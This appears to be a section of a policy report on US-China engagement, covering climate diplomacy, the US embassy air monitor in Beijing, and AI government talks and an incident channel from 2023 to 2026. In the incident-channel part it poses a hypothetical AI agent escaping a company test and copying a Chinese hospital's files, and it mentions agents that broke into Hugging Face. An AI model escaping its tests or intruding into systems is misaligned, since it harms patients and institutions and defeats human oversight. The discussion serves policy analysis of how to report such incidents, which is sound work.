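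Burke suggests that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office in January 2017. China's commitment to Australia three months later makes that harder to believe, at least as an account of its official position. Burke also suggests that the distinction between commercial and national security espionage weakened. During Trump's first term, American officials increasingly described economic strength as part of national security. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify stealing a semiconductor design.

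## Climate and air pollution

People who defend engagement cite climate more often than any other field. On the day in September 2015 when Xi promised to stop commercial hacking, he and Obama also issued a joint statement on climate change. The climate part of the summit has lasted better than the hacking promise. China still belongs to the Paris Agreement, which the two presidents were then preparing, although the United States has since left it twice.

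### Copenhagen, 2009

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries took on binding emission targets and strict reporting rules, while developing countries, including China, had almost no duties. By 2008 China was the world's largest emitter. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States wanted China to make commitments and let outsiders check them, and the top American envoy called for independent verification (Heilprin and Anna, 2009). The United States then offered to contribute to a $100 billion fund for poor countries, provided that all major nations accepted "transparent verification". Lee says in *China Fears Climate Change Openness* that everyone in the room knew this condition was mainly about China.

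At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, China refused international checking almost to the end. Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities* describes the last meeting, at which Premier Wen Jiabao accepted wording that allowed some checking. Senior members of his delegation objected openly. One shouted and wagged a finger at Obama, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate it. According to AFP (2009), the final text promised that verification would respect national sovereignty.

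China also blocked a global goal of halving emissions from their 1990 level by 2050. According to Cao's *When China said “no”*, one Chinese delegate calculated that the goal would have allowed the world to emit 10.5 billion tonnes a year, when China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005. Cao adds that the United States had little to offer in return, since the climate bill before Congress would have cut its emissions to only about 4 percent below the 1990 level by 2020.

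Worry about growth explains why China refused a cap. It explains China's refusal of inspection less well, unless Chinese officials saw inspection as a first step towards a cap, as they may well have.

### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

Obama and Xi announced new targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) gives each side's numbers:

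- The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025.
- China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and wanted about 20 percent of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by 2030.

China had never before agreed to a peak in its emissions, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*. To meet the energy target, it would have to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other clean capacity, more than the capacity of all its coal-fired plants at the time. But the peak target let China's emissions grow for about 15 more years.

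The Paris Agreement of December 2015 has the same basic design. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator from 2009 to 2016, explains it in *The Paris Agreement and Its Future* (Stern 2018). Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. All countries must report their emissions and progress, submit to expert review, and update their targets every five years. Australia had proposed a version of this design in 2009, and the two presidents showed that the two largest emitters could both accept it.

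Some of the Paris Agreement's wording can be traced to joint statements by the US and China. The 1992 climate treaty said that countries had "common but differentiated responsibilities", which developing countries took to exempt them permanently. In 2014 Obama and Xi added "in light of different national circumstances", and the Paris Agreement includes the same qualification. This addition matters because a country's circumstances change as it gets richer. In their September 2015 statement, which USC reproduces, Obama and Xi backed stronger reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that need it "in light of their capacities". The Paris text uses nearly the same words.

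China therefore moved a long way on outside review. But the West also moved towards China on binding targets. China had gone to Copenhagen determined to avoid legally binding commitments, and it did not have to accept a binding emissions target there or in Paris. The United States also wanted to avoid a binding target, because the Senate would not have approved one.

Stern says the agreement is a bet that "rising norms and expectations" will push countries to do more, because failing to act will hurt their reputations. Johnston calls this kind of pressure social influence.

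### What China wanted anyway

China had at least three reasons of its own to burn less fossil fuel. Smog had become a political problem, and Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution" in March 2014, eight months before the joint announcement. China imports most of its oil, much of it by sea, and a blockade could cut off those shipments but not domestic wind power. Chinese companies already led the world in making solar panels, so a global shift to clean energy would bring them customers.

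In 2014 the Obama administration cited economic reform, China's plans against air pollution, and Xi's call for an "energy revolution" as reasons for its confidence that China would meet its target for peak emissions.

*Todd Stern* (2019), an interview on the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast, presents the case for engagement. From 2009 the Obama administration persistently raised climate change at senior levels, and Secretary of State Clinton seated Stern prominently on her first visit to China as secretary to show the Chinese that he spoke with authority. The host credits Stern's counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, with helping to shift Chinese policy. But his summary is modest, saying that "high-level nudging" can get a foreign power to do what suits both Washington and itself.

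Status was probably part of the US-China climate announcement's appeal to China. Inside Energy and Environment (2014) found that Chinese and American media emphasized very different things in covering it. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015) reviews Chinese commentaries, one of which called climate cooperation the basis of a new kind of relationship between great powers. A Chinese leader could value that relationship as much as cleaner air.

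Engagement is more likely to have changed policy on gases other than carbon dioxide, which China had less to gain from cutting. Hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in air conditioners, warm the climate but don't cause smog. Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work on phasing them down, nearly 200 countries adopted a global agreement to do so in 2016, and China accepted it in 2021. China also said it would write a national methane plan, in a joint declaration with the United States in Glasgow in November 2021, and it published one two years later. The plan commits China to little, since it has no overall target for cutting methane.

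### Two interruptions

China made its most ambitious climate promise when American engagement was at its weakest. In September 2020 Xi told the United Nations that China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060, meaning it would remove as much carbon dioxide as it emitted. President Trump had already given notice that the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect six weeks after the speech.

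This counts against the idea that Chinese policy simply follows talks with Washington, but it doesn't rule out foreign influence. European leaders had pressed Xi for a stronger target at a video summit eight days before the speech. By then Xie Zhenhua, who had negotiated with Stern for years, was running a climate institute at Tsinghua University that modelled routes to neutrality. He may have kept using some of what he learned from the talks after they ended.

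At first the goal existed only in official statements. Myllyvirta (2021), in *China’s CO2 emissions see first quarterly fall since post-lockdown surge*, estimates that emissions rose about 9 percent in the first half of 2021, when China was spending heavily to revive its economy after the pandemic. Emissions then fell slightly in the third quarter.

China caused the second interruption in August 2022, when it suspended climate talks with the United States and cut military contacts after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali that November.

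China kept its climate targets during the three-month break in talks with the Americans. Xi repeated them at the Party Congress in October 2022, while insisting that China should build its new energy system before dismantling the old one. China added a record amount of solar power that year, about 87 gigawatts. It also approved roughly 100 gigawatts of new coal plants, partly because power shortages in 2021 and a drought in 2022 had frightened officials. Neither trend seems to have had much to do with the Americans. Three months is too short to prove this, but if Chinese policy had depended on the talks, one might have expected at least one target to slip.

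### From Sunnylands to the 2035 target

In November 2023, before another meeting between Biden and Xi, the two governments issued the Sunnylands statement, which their envoys had negotiated in California. They set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s and supported a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also said their next targets, for 2035, would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, whereas China's earlier headline targets had covered only carbon dioxide.

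Trump ordered a second withdrawal from Paris in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In September 2025, Xi announced that China would cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. ERR's *Hiina CO2 heitkogused pole viimase 18 kuu jooksul tõusnud* (2025) describes this as China's first promise of an actual cut and reports that the EU's climate commissioner found it disappointing. The target covers all greenhouse gases, as the Sunnylands statement said it would. Other governments had also asked for this, so it can't be credited to the Americans alone, but China kept the wider coverage even as the United States was leaving the agreement.

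Chinese emissions have been roughly flat since March 2024. The estimates below cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement and come from Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group in Helsinki. He published them in analyses such as *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta 2026). Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) and Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026) give the later figures.

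| Period | Change from a year earlier | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | up 0.8% | A rebound after the pandemic, then a plateau |
| 2025 | down 0.3% | A fall in cement emissions outweighed a slight rise from fossil fuels |
| January to March 2026 | up 2% | The grid wasted more wind and solar power |
| April to June 2026 | down 1% | War in the Middle East cut oil supplies |
| July to September 2026 | down 3.1% | Oil and coal use both fell |

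China's emissions may therefore have peaked about six years before the date it gave in 2014. American emissions in 2025 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, short of Obama's target.

Climate policy is only part of the reason for the plateau. dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken* suggests that a slump in construction may explain the fall in cement and steel emissions. Myllyvirta expects oil use to rebound somewhat if prices fall. China is still building coal plants, and in late 2025 it was on course to miss its five-year goal for emissions per unit of GDP, according to Srivastava's *COP30* (2025). But it added 240 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first nine months of 2025, and in the first half of 2026 coal supplied less than half of its electricity for the first time.

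These results mostly support safety in parallel. Chinese policy continued after the Americans left and returned, and after the talks stopped and restarted. It went furthest where it brought cleaner air, more secure energy supplies or sales. Engagement seems to have affected the timing and form of China's promises, which gases they covered, and how China reports on them.

### A monitor on the embassy roof

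The much smaller case of Beijing's air shows more clearly how foreign information changed a Chinese rule. In 2008 the American embassy there installed an air monitor out of concern for its staff's health, according to *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities*. The embassy began tweeting hourly readings of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that people can breathe deep into their lungs. China's official index then covered larger particles but not PM2.5.

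One day in November 2010, the U.S. embassy's account described the air as "Crazy Bad". Hasan and Myllyvirta say in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that the programmers had added the label as a joke and never expected a reading high enough to trigger it.

Late in 2011, officials rated Beijing's air as only slightly polluted during smog that grounded hundreds of flights. Pan Shiyi, a property developer, asked his more than 7.4 million followers on the Chinese site Weibo whether the government should introduce a standard for fine particles (PM2.5) that year. More than 37,700 people voted, and 92 percent said yes, according to Solar Daily's *Celebrities pressure China over pollution gauge*. The environment ministry's own consultation also found support for monitoring the particles.

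The government gave way quickly. In January 2012 Beijing began to publish trial readings from a single station. The station was across town from the embassy, so nobody could compare its readings directly with the embassy's (The Ecologist's *Blue Skies or Little White Lies?*). Within weeks the government had added PM2.5 to the national air standard, and every provincial capital was to start monitoring it that year (Caixin's *China Goes to War on PM2.5*, 2012).

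Officials still resented the embassy's readings. In June 2012 a vice-minister, Wu Xiaoqing, said that foreign missions that published air data were breaking Chinese rules and violating the spirit of the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations, according to Eco-Business' *China says only it has right to monitor air pollution*. The United States refused to stop and said Chinese embassies were welcome to monitor the air in Washington (AFP's *US won't stop tweeting China air quality readings* (2012)).

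Chinese officials had a fair technical complaint about the embassy's readings. Zhou, a Greenpeace campaigner, points out in *The diplomacy of air pollution* that the embassy applied a scale designed for 24-hour averages to hourly readings, which made brief peaks look like whole days of terrible air. Zhou also criticises China's official figures, which for years had averaged only 11 hours of the day.

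This case meets the tests of timing and channel well. Shine's *Nation to adopt stricter air pollution standard* reports that even Xinhua, the state news agency, linked growing public concern to the American monitor. But the environment ministry had already planned to make PM2.5 data available nationwide by 2016. The readings and the public anger probably brought Chinese monitoring in a few years earlier than it would otherwise have come.

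China went much further after severe smog in January 2013. That year it started a national programme to monitor pollution and publish the results in real time, and adopted an action plan that set targets for local governments. Hasan and Myllyvirta link the plan to the "Crazy Bad" reading, but that reading came nearly three years earlier, and the 2013 smog is a more obvious cause.

The monitors also gave outsiders a way to check Chinese data. Researchers compared official and American readings in five cities between 2015 and 2017, and found signs that local governments in four of them had under-reported pollution, particularly on bad days, as the non-comparability view predicts. Still, *Toward clean air in developing countries*, by Khalid, Li and colleagues, reports that PM2.5 in Beijing fell about 48 percent from its 2014 level on the American monitors' own readings. This improvement takes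 the practice to step five of the scale.

In March 2025 the State Department stopped publishing data from its air-quality monitors around the world, citing a lack of funds, while China's own network kept running. In 2026 China introduced a stricter PM2.5 benchmark, which 18 of its 31 provincial capitals exceeded in the first half of the year, according to CREA's *China H1 2026 Air quality review* (2026).

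### Did embassy monitors work elsewhere?

Beijing could have been a lucky case, but the United States later put monitors in dozens of other cities, which allows a broader test. *U.S. Embassy Air-Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) uses satellite-based estimates of air pollution from 1998 to 2019 for 466 cities in 136 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 2020, 50 of these cities, in 36 countries, had an embassy monitor. The study compares the change in pollution in those cities after the monitor arrived with the change in cities without one.

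The embassy monitors lowered PM2.5 by an estimated 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. For the median city in 2019, the reduction in early deaths was worth $127 million a year, counting only people within 10 kilometres of the embassy. Local interest in air quality also rose, which fits the idea that information leads to public pressure. The State Department saved money too, because it pays diplomats extra for living in polluted places. Hasan and Myllyvirta report a median saving of $33,971 a year per embassy, compared with an annual cost of $9,712 per monitor.

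The United States did not choose the cities at random, and it may have picked places where pollution was already becoming a political issue. The satellite estimates also depend partly on ground measurements, so a new monitor might have affected them, although Jha and La Nauze checked their results with a second dataset. An average across 36 countries can't show how much of Beijing's improvement the embassy caused.

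The embassy monitor only loosely fits the definition of engagement, since its readings were intended for Americans. It had influence because it published information that Chinese citizens could use themselves.

### How AI differs

Air pollution and carbon emissions are easier to check from outside than AI safety. Beijing residents could see from their windows that the official pollution figures were wrong, and satellites can measure dirty air without China's permission. Outsiders can also cross-check carbon dioxide estimates against fuel and electricity data, although many of those figures are official. Much of what matters in AI safety happens inside a company before it releases a model, so the public has no similar way to notice that a company skipped testing its model for dangerous biological capabilities.

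Cutting emissions also created an export industry. A province that builds a battery factory gains jobs and tax revenue when other countries' climate policies increase demand for batteries. A safety test takes an AI developer time and money, and brings little commercial return unless customers or regulators demand it. China's self-interest may therefore promote AI safety less than it promoted clean energy, at least until an accident causes alarm.

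American climate policy was also less steady than China's. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol and abandoned it in 2001, joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It also rescinded the legal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for federal limits on them, that year (*Rebuilding GeoHealth*). If China had followed American climate policy closely, it would have had to reverse course several times. Western AI norms have shifted too, though over a much shorter period.

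## Government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Chinese and Western officials have held public talks about the dangers of advanced AI since November 2023, when Britain invited China to a summit at Bletchley Park. Nearly three years later the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have published very little about how either will work, and their accounts of the agreement differ.

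### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The Bletchley Declaration names the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories promise to study the risks together, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to a plan for governments to help test new models before release. Britain had reserved that session for like-minded countries, so China's absence from the plan is poor evidence of what its officials would have accepted.

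Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

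The most specific result of the Biden years came from a meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The two governments issued no joint text, but both reported that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Engagement probably influenced China's promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had adopted the same policy in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China did so six months later. But China probably gave up little by making the promise, because the Party keeps nuclear weapons under tight central control and its leaders have no obvious wish to give the decision to a machine. Outsiders can't inspect Chinese launch procedures, so the norm is still at step one (official words) of the five-step scale.

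### Who signed which declaration

Governments also negotiated non-binding declarations, some at the summits that followed Bletchley and others at separate conferences on military AI.

| Date | Declaration | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | American-led declaration on military AI | Yes | No |
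| May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul | Yes | No |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit statement, Paris | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, Spain | No | No |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit declaration, New Delhi | Yes | Yes |

China did not sign more of these texts over time, although it might be expected to if contact steadily drew it towards Western norms. American behaviour was just as uneven. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris text, which China signed, and a year later neither country signed the one on military AI.

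China doesn't always reject a norm when it declines to sign a text that contains it. The blueprint it turned down in September 2024 called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi affirmed much the same thing to Biden in Lima. Xi may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or he may have preferred to make the promise to an American president rather than in a text that other countries had drafted.

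China still supports the governance of military AI in general terms. In late November 2026, its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a statement backing stronger multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. The statement does not commit China to any of the texts it has declined to sign since the Netherlands hosted the first of the military AI conferences.

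### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Singer, writing the day before the leaders met, thought AI talks had better prospects than in 2024. New American models were finding software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. China had also begun to invest more in AI safety. He suggested starting with methods of testing models for extreme risks, such as how to organise a red team. He opposed sharing the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

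American and Chinese officials described the results of the May summit differently. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, instead described something closer to a set of rules, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. Trump said the leaders had talked about "guardrails".

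The first exchange took about four months to arrange. On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about rumours of AI talks in the coming weeks. Its spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication, Shao and Feng (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua. The talks took place on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock phrase that the ministry also used for the tariff talks.

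Trump did not seem eager for new commitments. On the day of his main meeting with Xi in Washington, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

Each government published the main results in its own document, the White House late on 25 September and China the next day. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel, and says the next round would take place in November.

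The US and China disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or "SI", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording", which doesn't amount to adopting it. Trump claimed Xi had seemed to like the term, and China neither confirmed nor denied this.

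The difference may only be a courtesy to Trump, but it could matter later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if an ordinary AI agent broke into a bank, an official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could argue that the channel was never meant for such systems.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. On 28 September a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" to global governance of AI and repeated that the United Nations should play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump and Xi can still exchange warnings about dangerous incidents, but they are unlikely to agree on an international body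 to set rules.

### Testing, chips and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York about what the next talks might cover. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV reported much the same in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) and added that the Americans would raise AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

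Bessent's proposal resembles what Singer had recommended in May and the exchange of testing methods that Sheehan favours. It could affect practice more directly than anything else on the agenda, since a better test might reach the engineers who decide whether a model is safe to release. But Bessent described what the United States expects, and China does not seem to have published a matching promise.

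Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This closes an important way around the earlier rules, because a company in Hangzhou doesn't need to import a chip if it can use one in Malaysia over the internet.

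Chip controls have strained the AI talks from the start. China's delegates wanted to discuss them in Geneva. Singer and Sheehan both warn against trading chips for promises about safety. Holding the AI dialogue inside trade negotiations makes that exchange easier to propose, because the officials involved already bargain over tariffs and exports. But China's negotiators could ask why the United States wants to keep building AI faster than everyone else if it is dangerous enough to need joint talks.

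Bessent answered a similar question after the Shenzhen summit by saying that the United States "must stay ahead", but that agreeing to keep humans involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes him calling Chinese models "dangerous" and saying that any AI-based attack comes from them. His claim about attacks is wrong as a general claim, because agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the American AI platform Hugging Face four months earlier.

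Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm, hour-long meeting at which both said relations should stay stable. Beijing had broken off earlier talks because of Taiwan, so it was a good sign that this meeting went ahead, though it may only show that chips matter less to Beijing than Taiwan does. Bessent said Chinese companies were placing few orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. He has an obvious interest in playing down the effect of the controls. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions could still strain the truce.

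### Humans in military decisions

In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

China's account was more general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese word translated as "security" is presumably *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", so the scope of the phrase is unclear. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's but don't mention the military.

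Bessent's version is also ambiguous, because its first half covers "any" military decision and its second half only "major" actions. A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck would violate the first half but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as major, how much a human must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

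The amount of human involvement matters a great deal, because an officer who has four seconds to approve a list of targets is technically involved in the decision but has little time to judge the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

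The understanding has had no visible effect on American practice either. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills introduced in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI had not passed when Frudd wrote in November.

Both governments published the nuclear promise they made in Lima. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but it is known only from one American official's account, so a Chinese or American general could later deny that it exists without contradicting any document.

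### Did the November round take place?

The two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was separate from the AI dialogue that their officials had promised to hold in November. A report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dates the dialogue to 27 November. It says that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the September round, and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participant list. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. It suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

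By early December there seemed to be no public report that the officials had met on 27 November, or that either side had postponed or cancelled the meeting. They may have met without announcing it, but the silence is odd for a dialogue meant partly to reassure the rest of the world.

The trade talks have been easier to follow. The new Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi also agreed in May to set up, met by video on 13 November. Its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to make progress on than AI or chip controls.

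Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi planned to attend. The known issues awaiting them mostly concern trade: a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government seems to have announced a plan to sign an AI agreement there.

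### How an incident channel could work

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement, but they have not said which incidents it covers or what one side must tell the other. The White House also gave no start date, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. In his November speech, Bessent still said the two sides were establishing the channel.

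A hypothetical case shows what the channel would need. An AI agent with internet access escapes a test at an American company, gets into a Chengdu hospital's computers and starts copying files. The hospital's staff see an attack from an American address and cannot tell that nobody ordered it.

The American government has to learn of the escape before it can warn China. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has such a rule, but companies report to the state, not to Washington. They usually have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Copied hospital files might well fall under the longer deadline, and by then the Chinese government would have reached its own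 conclusions about the incident.

Officials would also need a threshold, so that they don't call Beijing about every misbehaving chatbot. The experts disagree about where to put it:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
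- Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, would require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

The escaped agent in Chengdu meets Triolo's threshold as soon as it gets in. It meets Chan's only when the hospital has to stop treating patients, and it may never meet Karson and Koh's. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more of them, and companies will resist telling a rival government about every escape. A high threshold reserves the channel for real emergencies, but a channel that officials rarely use is more likely to fail when they need it. Karson and Koh try to prevent this with regular non-emergency exchanges.

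Somebody then has to explain what happened, and a diplomat on the night shift may not know what an AI agent is or whether it can copy itself to other machines. Triolo wants technical staff dedicated to the task, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Karson and Koh suggest pairing the US State Department, which already runs an office for exchanging nuclear notifications, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would have the Chinese foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has technical expertise and access to senior leaders.

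So far, the two governments have instead discussed AI within their trade talks, through the teams of two economic officials, Bessent and He Lifeng. That may have been the quickest way to start, since those teams already met regularly. Keeping the AI channel there permanently looks risky, because a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

Sensitive information is harder to handle. The hospital can remove the agent faster if the Americans explain more about it, but a full report might reveal how the company builds its models, or a software flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such details. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts about the incident and leave out intelligence and arguments about blame. In the Chengdu case, the first message could contain the time of the escape, the addresses the agent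 was using and a way to block it, without describing the model.

Karson and Koh would also exclude from the channel attacks that clearly come from a hostile state. But in the first few hours, it may be unclear to everyone whether an incident was deliberate. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI, and a hospital dealing with one can't tell which kind it is facing. That uncertainty is the main reason for having a channel. It would be better for officials to use it before they know the cause, even if some calls turn out to concern ordinary hacking.

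Even a well-designed message may go unanswered, as happened on the military hotlines. Karson and Koh mainly propose putting the channel in civilian agencies, which they consider less exposed to political disputes than the armed forces. This may help, but it doesn't guarantee a reply, since Beijing suspended climate talks as well as military ones in 2022. The quick calls between Chinese and Indian border commanders suggest another remedy. Technical staff could reply without waiting for political clearance if China's leaders gave them standing permission to acknowledge a warning and pass it on.

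China has some reason to want talks on AI. Its national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned about technology slipping out of control. Karson and Koh argue that if both governments fear roughly the same dangers, neither has much reason to demand concessions for taking part in them. Incidents in 2026 may have strengthened those fears, because the escaped agents at Hugging Face were American and could have ended up on Chinese computers.

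### Have the talks changed any rule or practice?

None of the talks since Bletchley has clearly changed a safety rule or a developer's practice in either country. Their best result is the sentence on nuclear weapons from Lima, which changed what China says. The dialogue and the channel are commitments to communicate and could count as step two. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is barely at step one, because only one side has described it.

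Both governments became more worried about AI between 2024 and 2026, but the talks are an unlikely cause. China's emergency plan came out in a year with no known official AI dialogue with the United States. Singer's example of growing Chinese concern, the Shanghai AI Lab's set of tests for extreme risks, also predates the 2026 summits. Karson and Koh attribute the change in the United States mainly to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. After its limited release, the Trump administration issued an executive order to strengthen oversight of frontier models. In both countries, the concern seems to have made the talks possible rather than resulted from them.

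This is roughly what safety in parallel predicts, although that view also expects the talks to spread some useful knowledge. They may have done so if the November round took place and officials compared testing methods, but nobody outside the talks could know yet. The non-comparability view correctly predicted that the two sides would describe their agreements differently, but most of the differences are in names and emphasis, and the two accounts matched on the nuclear sentence. The assimilation view has the least support so far, since no Chinese rule can be traced to wording from a summit.

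Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to hold back. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks talking about risk is the most realistic short-term goal.

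The channel could eventually lead to new domestic rules, because it can't work well without them. If Washington required AI companies to report escapes within hours so that it could warn Beijing, or if a Chinese regulator adopted a reporting threshold that the two sides had negotiated, the new rule would be fairly easy to trace to the talks.

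## Safety pledges and risk frameworks of Chinese AI developers

In May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, along with 15 other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

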